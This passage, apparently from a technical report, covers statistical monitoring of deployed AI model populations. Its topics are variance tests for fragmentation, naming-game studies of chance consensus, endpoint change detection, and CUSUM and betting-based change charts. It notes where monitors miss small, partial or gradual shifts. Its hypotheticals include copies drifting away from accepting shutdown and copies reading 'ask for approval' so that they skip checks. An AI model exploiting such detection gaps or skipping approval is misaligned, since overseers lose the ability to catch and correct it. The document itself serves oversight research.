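The second derivative is negative within one standard deviation of the mean and positive beyond it. The midpoint is *G*/2 from each mean. If *G* is less than 2σ, both curves bend downward there, and the combined distribution has a single peak in the middle. If *G* is more than 2σ, both bend upward there, which creates a valley with a peak on each side.

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) uses this argument to correct a textbook example. American men and women in their twenties differ by 5.2 inches in average height, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.75 inches. Two peaks would require a difference of about 6.1 inches, so the combined distribution has only one. Inferring two groups from two peaks can also be an error. A 1914 photograph of 175 male students lined up by height shows two peaks.

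The valley is hard to see even at a distance slightly above 2σ. Schilling and colleagues calculate that a valley 36% below the peaks requires a distance of about 3σ. Groups of unequal size must be further apart to produce a second peak at all, about 2.7σ for a 30/70 split and 3.3σ for a 10/90 split.

Measurement noise widens both groups and can hide a split completely. Suppose that half the copies accept shutdown with probability 0.4 and the other half with probability 0.6, whatever the prompt. A copy's average over *n* answers has a standard deviation of √(0.24/n):

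| Answers per copy | Standard deviation within each group | Distance between groups | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 1.3 standard deviations | one peak |
| 24 | 0.100 | 2.0 | one flat peak |
| 54 | 0.067 | 3.0 | two peaks with a clear valley |
| 100 | 0.049 | 4.1 | two well-separated peaks |

The true split is the same in every row. If copies also react differently to particular prompts, the observer needs more prompts as well as more answers. The estimated between-instance variance has the noise subtracted, so it can show growing divergence before separate peaks appear.

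### When growing divergence counts as fragmentation

An observer can conclude that a population has fragmented if the results meet three conditions:

1. The growth in between-instance variance exceeds what the null test produces.
2. The same instances fall into the same groups when the observer measures them again.
3. Group membership predicts answers to prompts that played no part in forming the groups.

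To build the null distribution, the observer measures an unchanged population twice, repeats this many times or simulates it, and records how much the estimated variance between instances differs by chance. To show that conversation caused the growth in variance, the observer also needs a matched baseline without discussion, because a population can diverge without any discussion, as the GPT-4.1 agents did.

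Testing copies a second time shows whether apparent groups are only noise. Suppose the average scores of 100 identical copies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an observer splits the copies at the mean. The two halves will differ by about 0.16 on the first test but, on average, will not differ on the second. The apparent groups among copies of Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model would also disappear on a second test.

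A persistent gap can come from two separate groups or from a smooth range of lasting differences, since the top and bottom halves of a smooth range would also stay apart. Alongside the mixture model or the dip test, the observer can check whether copies that scored above their group's average tend to do so again. They will in a smooth range but not in two tight groups, where the only lasting difference is between the groups.

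A copy should not have its answers from the first test in its context when it takes the second. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues showed agents their own recent opinions, so some of the stability they measured may come from agents repeating themselves. To avoid this, an observer can restore each copy's memory to its state before testing and ask the questions in a new conversation.

The observer can use new prompts to test how general a difference between two groups is. The groups may disagree about one question because some copies have a note in memory that mentions it. If the observer forms the groups from 20 prompts about oversight and the gap remains on 20 others, the difference is more likely to be in the aim itself. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the same six statements in every round, and Nasim and Fay followed one claim per run, so neither study tested whether its clusters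 would predict answers to other questions.

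## Naming games in which chance produces agreement

When instances learn from one another, chance alone can produce a coherent shift. Such a shift seems unlike noise because nearly all instances move the same way by similar amounts. Naming games make the role of chance easy to see, because researchers can offer the agents options that are all equally good.

### Conventions among language models

In a naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name for the same thing from a fixed list. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents at a time, all based on one model. An agent gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Its prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

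When the available names were ten letters, populations of all four models each settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 population rounds, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. The winning letter varied between runs of the same model, but some letters won much more often than others.

This collective bias also appeared in a version with only two letters, Q and M, where agents without memories chose each about equally often but populations favoured M. The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way agents responded to their memories. After two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. These two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

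Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they asked all interpreted the game as having a single partner. Training data also doesn't obviously explain why different letters win in different runs. The objection affects whether the agreement counts as spontaneous, but not whether chance can determine which letter wins.

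### How one arbitrary choice spreads

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) gives a simple model of how chance produces agreement. The model has *N* agents and *K* labels, and no label is better than another.

1. Each agent holds a probability for every label. At the start, all these probabilities are 1/K.
2. Two agents are picked at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
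3. The speaker draws a label at random according to its own probabilities.
4. The listener moves a fraction *a* of the way toward that label. Its probability for the label becomes (1 − a) × old probability + a, and its other probabilities shrink by the factor 1 − a.

The adaptation rate *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the instance effect a(i, t) in the measurement model. With two labels, A and B, and a = 0.2, a listener that hears A raises its probability of saying A from 0.50 to 0.60. If it later says A, the next listener treats that as new evidence, even though the first speaker chose A at random. This is neutral drift, a change in a population that comes from chance copying, with no option favoured.

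The population drifts because each speaker randomly draws a single label. If speakers passed on their full probabilities instead, a population that started at 50:50 would stay there, because every listener would hear exactly what it already believed.

To measure agreement, Tanaka averages each label's probability over all agents, squares these averages and adds them up. The result, *U*, is 1/K when all labels are equally popular and 1 when everyone uses the same label. The average change in *U* per interaction is

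change when speakers share full probabilities + (a²/N²) × average of (1 − sum of the speaker's squared probabilities)

The second term is the variance that sampling adds. At the start, the first term is zero and the second is (a²/N²)(1 − 1/K). The two-label case confirms this. The listener's probability for A moves up or down by 0.5a, so the population average moves by 0.5a/N. Both directions are equally likely, so the expected change in the average is zero. But *U*, which equals 0.5 + 2 × (average − 0.5)², rises by a²/(2N²) in either case.

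A speaker may also send several labels at once. If it draws *m* labels independently and the listener moves toward their mix, the injected variance is divided by *m*. Assuming that the agents' probabilities stay similar to each other, the number of interactions needed to reach a chosen level of agreement U* is about

t = (mN²/a²) × log[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)]

The time grows with N² because each interaction moves the average by a random step of size proportional to a/N, and a random walk needs about (N/a)² such steps to cover a fixed distance. Suppose there are two labels, with a = 0.2, m = 1 and U* = 0.9, which means about 95% average support for one label. Eight agents then need about 2,600 interactions (320 population rounds), and 800 agents need about 26 million (32,000 rounds).

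If all agents end up with label A, the mean probability of saying A has risen from 0.5 to 1, and the variance between instances is zero, as it was at the start. By the definition used for aims, this is a coherent shift. In a second population with the same starting conditions, the shift is equally likely to go toward B. (Tanaka proves that full consensus always follows when a = 1. For smaller *a*, the evidence comes from simulations.)

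### When a weak bias decides the outcome

Now suppose speakers slightly favour A. Tanaka multiplies a speaker's odds of saying A by e^h, where *h* measures the bias. With h = 0.01, a speaker that would have said A 50% of the time says it 50.25% of the time.

Near the 50:50 point, this bias raises the population average by about ah/4 per round. Chance alone would need on the order of mN/a² rounds to produce a consensus, and over that time the bias adds up to mNh/(4a). It therefore dominates when mNh/a is well above 1 and hardly matters when mNh/a is well below 1. Tanaka's approximation for the probability that A wins is

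P(A wins) = 1/[1 + exp(−mNh/a)]

The crossover from chance to bias comes at a population size of about a/(m|h|). For a = 0.2, m = 1 and h = 0.01, that is 0.2/0.01, or 20 agents:

| Agents | mNh/a | Probability that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |
| 800 | 40 | almost 100% |

The crossover rises with *a*, because each random label has more influence, and falls with *m*, because longer messages contain less noise.

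Tests of single agents can easily miss a bias of this size. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, detecting a preference of 50.25% with 80% power takes about 310,000 choices from an agent without memories. Flint Ashery and colleagues used at most 10,000 per model, enough to detect a preference of about 51.4%. Agents could pass such a test and still choose the same label every time in a population of 800.

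### Tests of the model

Tanaka tested the predictions on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using three made-up five-letter labels and no rewards. The tests covered nine population sizes N, from 2 to 32 agents, with five runs per model and size (90 in all). Early drift fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before consensus grew roughly as N². For each model, a single fitted value of *a* described the curves for all sizes well. In a separate test, four GPT-4o agents chose among ten labels and sent m labels per message, with m from one to four and ten runs per length. Drift fell roughly as 1/m.

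The results on consensus time are less certain than the close fit suggests. Each run lasted only 30 rounds, and the averages include only runs that ended in consensus. If slow runs were more common in large populations, leaving them out would make those populations look faster than they are. The measurement also exaggerates agreement in small populations, because Tanaka took one answer per agent at each check. Two agents choosing at random among three labels give the same answer a third of the time, which would count as consensus.

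To look for the crossover, Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800. This fits the prediction, but Tanaka doesn't give the number of runs in the text.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence on group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded each model's probability of choosing each of two words for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. Simulated agents could then choose words using these probabilities without running the model, which made it feasible to simulate 1,000 populations of 24 agents for each of four models and eleven word pairs.

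The favoured word won more often in larger populations for every model and word pair. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" was 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% at four increasing population sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and word pair.

Some of the results do not fit a constant bias *h*. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A fixed preference could become stronger in a group but could not reverse, so the bias must depend on what the agents remember. Testing instances one at a time can therefore wrongly predict the direction of a group's bias.

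The speed of agreement also differs from Tanaka's formula, which predicts that the number of rounds grows in proportion to *N*. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations of up to 200 agents took about as many rounds as smaller ones. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that the number of interactions grows with N^(3/2) in the classical naming game, where agents follow fixed rules. The number of rounds in that game therefore grows with √N. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the language models that reached a convention did so at least twice as fast as the classical game, but two models never formed one.

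This is probably because agents in the rewarded game do more than copy at random. If they look back over several rounds and pick the more common name, an early lead that arose by chance grows. Chance can still determine which name wins, but the N² formula no longer gives the time needed to reach agreement.

The network of contacts can also affect which word wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the tables of probabilities and varied which agents could meet. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs under all conditions. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". When all agents could meet, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. When each agent had only four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with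 1,000 agents and 100% with 100,000. Chance would have less influence in larger populations, so a reversal that strengthens as the population grows must come from the network.

### One population is one observation

When a population reaches consensus, all its instances give the same label, so the intraclass correlation between them is 1 and the design effect equals the number of instances. A population of 800 instances therefore counts as one observation when used as evidence about why the population moved. Questioning more of the instances, or questioning each more often, measures the same chance outcome more precisely but does not add a second observation.

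The evidence about causes comes from replicate populations. If two labels are neutral, each population is equally likely to settle on either. The probability that *n* populations all settle on the same one is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, where the 2 allows for unanimity on either label. This is 0.063 for five populations and 0.031 for six, so at least six unanimous replicates are needed to bring the probability below 5%. If one replicate is allowed to disagree, at least nine are needed in total, which gives a probability of 0.039.

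Six replicates are enough to detect a bias only when it is strong. In Tanaka's example with 60 agents, the favoured label wins 95% of the time, and six replicates all agree on it about 75% of the time. With eight agents, it wins 60% of the time, and six replicates all agree on it only about 5% of the time. Detecting that weaker bias with 80% power would take about 190 replicates.

The probability of a result under chance also depends on where the population starts. In Tanaka's model with a = 1, a label's chance of winning equals its initial average share. Suppose copies initially support human oversight in 90% of their answers and then only imitate one another. Six out of six populations would end in full support 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so this result would not be evidence of a push. Two out of two would end in full opposition only 1% of the time (0.1²).

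A realistic chance model often needs more detail than this. When Alisch and colleagues ran their fifty-agent world ten times, some of the same pairs formed lasting relationships in several runs. Sociable agents would pair up repeatedly even if they chose partners at random, so the researchers also compared the results with a chance model that kept each agent's number of lasting partners the same. In the main version of the experiment, pairs still recurred more often than this model predicted, but they did not with other personas or AI models.

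### Whether a population moved and whether something pushed it

Repeated measurements of a single population are enough to show that its mean aim score has changed. A shift that arose by chance is as real as one with a cause, and may be as dangerous.

To find out whether something pushed the population, the observer needs replicates or a model of how far neutral drift would have carried it. For two labels that start at 50:50, Tanaka's formula for *U* implies that after *t* interactions

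variance of the population mean = ¼ × [1 − exp(−a²t/(mN²))]

This is the variance across hypothetical repeats of the run. Suppose the mean has moved by 0.10 in ten rounds, with a = 0.2 and m = 1. For 8 agents, the standard deviation under neutral drift is about 0.11, so drift could easily produce this change. For 800 agents, the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the same change is about nine standard deviations from zero.

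That conclusion depends on *a*. If listeners fully adopted whatever they heard (a = 1), the formula would give a standard deviation of about 0.056 for 800 agents, so a move of 0.10 would be less than two standard deviations from zero. The observer would have to estimate *a* separately, for example by showing instances a single message and measuring how much their answers change.

Researchers who study language change face a similar problem, because history provides only one English language. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) examines the Frequency Increment Test, which comes from population genetics. It uses the share *v* of speakers or texts that use one variant, measured at several times:

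1. Calculate the change in *v* between each pair of successive measurements.
2. Divide each change by the square root of v(1 − v) × elapsed time, because neutral drift is largest near 50% and grows with time.
3. Test whether the average of the scaled changes differs from zero. Under neutral drift it should not.

The test needs no estimate of *a*, because the scatter of the changes shows how strong the drift is. But it has little power when the bias is very weak, or when it is so strong that one variant takes over between measurements. The test also works poorly when *v* is close to 0 or 1, as *v* would be for an aim that nearly all copies support. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) adds that the results are unreliable when the scaled changes do not follow a normal distribution.

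Snowballing can also lead the test to reject neutral drift. If agents favour whichever label is ahead, the changes after the first few rounds all go in one direction, even if that label first got ahead by luck. In that case, replicate populations would still split evenly between the labels. A significant result from one population therefore shows that the agents did more than copy at random, but not that anything favoured the winner from the start.

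Agreement among replicates also does not identify the cause, which could be a preference in the shared weights, a quirk of the prompt or the network of contacts. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect. In a naming game, researchers could rewire the network while keeping everything else the same. To measure the effect of an outside influence, they could use the matched baselines described earlier.

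### How far labels resemble aims

Made-up labels suit a study of chance because models have almost no preference between them. Models usually do have preferences on questions about aims, partly because developers train them to give certain answers. Tanaka's formula assumes a small *h*, but it gives a rough idea of the difference. With *h* = 1, an otherwise undecided speaker gives the favoured answer 73% of the time. For *a* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the crossover is then at 0.2 agents, so bias would dominate in a population of any size.

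*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for discussions of opinions. Pairs of agents tended to converge on a particular position for each topic, often close to the opinion the model gave when it had not been assigned one. On some questions they instead moved toward agreeing with the statement under discussion, even when the researchers reversed its meaning. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations settled into patterns typical of that model.

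Copies may also adjust their aims less readily than their labels. Few of the personas that Atif and colleagues studied drifted after their first two conversations, which suggests that *a* is small for values, although the measured rates may underestimate drift. A smaller *a* slows the movement but lowers the crossover, so a given bias becomes more decisive.

A coherent shift in aims is therefore more likely than a shift in labels to follow a preference the copies already share. All replicates may then move toward the model's default position without outside influence. Their agreement would rule out chance, but only a matched baseline could show whether outside influence added to the movement. A shift away from the default in several replicates would be stronger evidence of outside influence.

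Chance remains a plausible explanation for agreement when a model has no clear preference, for example about which of two equally useful projects to put first or how to read an ambiguous instruction. Such a choice can still have serious consequences. If copies settle by chance on a reading of "ask for approval" that exempts small changes, they will all skip the same checks.

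## Hourly monitoring of 189 model endpoints

Researchers who run a naming game know when it started and what they changed, but an observer of a deployed model may not know when or how it changed, because the company hosting it can replace its weights, instructions or hardware without notice. The observer therefore has to keep measuring and decide each time whether something has changed.

In an early study in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. According to *You've Changed* by Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), the models' behaviour differed significantly between releases, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. But the releases were openly different versions, so the comparison could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

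In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months, looking for unannounced changes. An endpoint is an online address where programs send requests to a hosted model. Several companies may offer the same open model at separate endpoints. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

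### A test that needs one token

Each request in the new study consists of the letter "x", and the model returns a single token. About 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its 5 to 20 most likely first tokens. These show how close the alternatives were in probability, which can't be seen from the returned token alone.

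Log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature 0, so the test compares averages from two periods. For each token, it takes the absolute difference between the two average log probabilities. The test statistic *S* is the mean of these differences over all tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.2 to −0.8, *S* is (0.2 + 0.4)/2, or 0.3. To judge whether *S* is significant, the researchers shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled data give an *S* at least as large.

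Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of large parts of the network. They compared it with a quiz of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, an existing method that compares the text of answers to 25 prompts:

| Test | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
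|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 95% intervals of the first two tests overlap (0.86 to 0.96 and 0.80 to 0.94), so the lower cost is better established than the higher accuracy.

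### Thirty-seven suspected changes

On the live endpoints, the researchers did not know when a model had changed, so they chose a strict alarm rule. Every hour, they calculated *S* for the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule excludes many subtle changes that the test can detect in the laboratory.

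The rule's false-alarm rate is unknown. Twelve standard deviations would be practically impossible by chance if the values were independent and normally distributed. But successive values of *S* share 47 of their 48 responses, so 100 of them contain much less information about ordinary variation than 100 independent values would.

The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect more stability. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years of monitoring, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

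Detecting a change in a model or how it is served does not show that the model's aims have changed. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts text to tokens. A new chip, a new set of standing instructions or a completely different model could trigger the same alarm.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

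Most endpoints do not report log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the returned text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token.

Low temperature makes such prompts extremely sensitive. A model gives each token a score, then divides the scores by the temperature before calculating probabilities. Suppose two tokens tie and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. If one token already leads clearly, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature. Temperature 0 is therefore a good setting for detecting that something has changed when using border inputs, but a poor one for an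 aim score.

The theory behind the method assumes a small change in the weights, independent repeated draws and exact ties between the top tokens. Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, and the researchers attribute the ones they found to rounding and to variation between runs on the servers. If a company enforced repeatable output, there might therefore be few border inputs to find.

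To find border inputs, the researchers sent each candidate prompt three times at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. For monitoring, they used up to five border inputs per endpoint, collecting 50 reference answers for each input and three new answers at each check. Three answers are so few that, with an exact two-way tie, all three will be the same a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³) even if nothing has changed. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵), so averaging over prompts helps. The researchers also required a change to persist for at least four days.

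They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

When a system hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of 20 comparisons on average. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The 189 endpoints produced about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% test would have given nearly 19,000 false positives if no endpoint had changed.

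One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 30 tests, each would have to reach the 0.17% level. But monitoring has no planned end, so the number of tests is unknown. Testing each day separately also wastes information, because five slightly low scores in a row may be good evidence of a change even if none is significant alone.

Change-point methods look for when the distribution producing the measurements changes. They are judged by their average run length, which is the average number of checks before a false alarm in an unchanged system, and their detection delay, which is the average number of checks between a real change and the alarm. A stricter threshold increases both.

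### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from a baseline. First, the observer converts each measurement to *y*, the number of standard deviations above or below the baseline mean. The chart then keeps one sum for increases and one for decreases:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + y − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − y − k)

The allowance *k* makes the sums shrink when deviations are small, and a sum never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best *k* is half the shift the observer wants to detect, because this value gives the shortest detection delay for a given average run length.

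Suppose that a population's mean aim score has a baseline of 0.90 and varies between daily measurements with a standard deviation of 0.02. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a week of results might look like this:

| Day | Mean aim score | *y* | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | −2.0 | 0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
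| 5 | 0.88 | −1.0 | 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | −2.5 | 2.0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.86 | −2.0 | 4.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single score is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the baseline. The lower sum was last zero on day 3, so the change probably began on day 4. The average score since then is 0.8625, so the estimated drop is about 0.04.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average run lengths for this setting and for a simpler chart that raises an alarm only when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from the baseline:

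| Shift in standard deviations | Checks until alarm, single-measurement chart | Checks until alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster at detecting small shifts and slightly slower at detecting large ones, so many engineers use both charts. A false alarm every 465 checks is acceptable for one daily chart, but hourly charts on 189 endpoints would produce one about every two and a half hours.

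Raising *h* reduces false alarms with a modest increase in detection delay. Doubling *h* to 10 increases the time between false alarms to about 70,000 checks, according to Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for CUSUM run lengths. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 10 checks to about 20. Together, the 189 endpoints would then produce a false alarm about every 16 days.

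These figures assume independent measurements and a known baseline. In practice, the observer estimates the baseline from a limited number of measurements, and about half the time the estimated standard deviation is too small. Ordinary variation then looks more unusual than it is, which causes more false alarms. The observer can compensate by measuring the unchanged system for longer, as in a null test, or by raising *h*.

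### Bayesian online detection

A CUSUM raises an alarm but does not give the probability that something has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible time since the last change, which they call the run length (a different quantity from the average run length of a chart). After each measurement, the algorithm does the following:

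1. For every possible run length, it calculates how well the data since that change predicted the new measurement.
2. It multiplies this by the run length's previous probability.
3. It splits the result between two possibilities: the run continues and grows by one, or a change occurs and the run length returns to zero. The probability of a change is the hazard rate.
4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

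The hazard rate is how often the observer expects changes. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, it would be about 1 in 10,000 for hourly checks. Suppose each measurement after a possible change is five times as probable under the new distribution as under the old one. The odds that the change happened at that time, compared with no change at all, start at about 1 to 10,000 and rise to about 1.6 to 1 after six measurements and 39 to 1 after eight. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, three measurements would give roughly even odds, so the choice of hazard rate strongly affects how quickly the observer reacts.

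Adams and MacKay assume that changes are abrupt and that the measurements between two changes are drawn independently from one distribution. A slow drift violates these assumptions, and their algorithm may represent it as a series of small jumps.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Another group of methods treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose that 5% of answers oppose an aim at baseline. A bettor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 4.8 after every opposing answer and by 0.8 after every supporting one. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20. An observer who raises an alarm at 20 units can therefore check after every answer and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm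 over the whole test. If the opposing share rises to 25%, the money grows at a rate that would reach 20 units after about 13 answers.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to toxic language. The test gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a small neural network learns from earlier results how to bet on the next batch. An observer can set a tolerance so that small differences do not count as a change. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models to different degrees. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

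A single bet is slow to detect a late change because it has usually lost most of its money by then. In the example above, 100 answers from an unchanged population would typically leave the bettor with about two millionths of a unit. After a change, it would then take about 73 answers to reach 20 units, instead of 13 when starting from one unit. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using e-detectors, which start a new one-unit bet at every step and add up the money from all the bets. If the alarm threshold is 1,000 units, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations.

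That guarantee requires knowing the baseline distribution. Zhou and colleagues use a sample of baseline data instead and prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the sample grows. In their experiments, 30 baseline observations were enough. The method also assumes that observations are independent, which may not be true of instances that communicate with each other.

### Two charts for a population

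An observer of many instances needs one chart for the population mean and another for the between-instance variance. At each check, the same instances answer the same prompts several times. The observer estimates the variance as before, by subtracting the noise from the spread of the instance averages, then converts the mean and the variance to standard deviations from their baselines.

In a simplified example, 50 identical instances each give 20 answers per check and support an aim in 95% of them, regardless of the prompt. If one instance drops to 55%, the population mean falls by only 0.008, or 1.2 standard deviations of its usual variation. A CUSUM with the settings above would take about eight checks to detect the drop. But the between-instance variance rises by 0.0031, or about six standard deviations, so the second chart would usually raise an alarm on the first or second check.

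If all 50 instances drop to 93% instead, the mean falls by 2.9 standard deviations and the first chart raises an alarm after about three checks. The second chart should not, because the instances are still identical. But yes-or-no answers vary more at 93% than at 95%, so the raw variance of the instance averages rises from 0.0024 to 0.0033. If the observer subtracted the old noise level, the second chart would raise a false alarm after four or five checks. The noise estimate for each check therefore has to come from that check's own repeated answers.

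The textbook chapter describes a similar problem in manufacturing. Its chart for spread uses each measurement's distance from the old mean, so a shift in the mean can also trigger it. In an example with drilled holes, the spread chart crossed its threshold briefly, but the mean chart crossed its own threshold and stayed beyond it, which showed that the mean had changed.

| Mean chart | Variance chart | Likely explanation |
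|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no change large enough to detect, or only more draw noise |
| alarm | no alarm | coherent shift, or a change in the servers, the judge or the recognition of tests |
| no alarm | increase | a few instances moved far, or groups moved in opposite directions |
| alarm | increase | a larger minority moved, or all moved by different distances |
| alarm or no alarm | decrease | instances became more alike |

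An increase in variance is a reason to apply the fragmentation criteria described earlier. Running two charts roughly doubles the false alarms, so the observer may want a higher threshold on each.

### Gradual change and sudden jumps

After a sudden jump, the measurements settle around a new level and the CUSUM rises at a steady average rate. During a gradual drift, the deviations keep growing, so the sum rises faster and faster. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software guide, recommends these charts for both small shifts and gradual drift. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per day would trigger an alarm on about day 15 if there were no noise. The sum would stay at zero for the first five days, so the chart would date the start of the drift several days late.

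Gradual drift is much harder to detect when the baseline moves too. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's responses with those of the day before. A sudden change of 2 in the average log probabilities could bring *S* well above the threshold of 1.0, but the same change spread evenly over 30 days would make successive days differ by only about 0.07. An observer concerned about slow changes in aims should therefore keep a fixed baseline from the start of deployment and compare every later measurement with it.

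### A fault that affected only some requests

A sudden fault can look gradual if it affects a growing share of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August.

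The early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Many users saw no problem, and the other two faults produced different symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The company's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Small partial faults are difficult to detect. Suppose that normal requests fail 10% of the time and misrouted ones 40%. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 10.24%, and detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 250,000 independent answers from before the fault and as many from after it. When 16% are misrouted, the failure rate is 14.8%, and about 740 answers from each period would be enough. Hourly requests to one endpoint would not help much at first either, because at the 0.8% level a day's 24 requests would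 include no misrouted ones 82% of the time.

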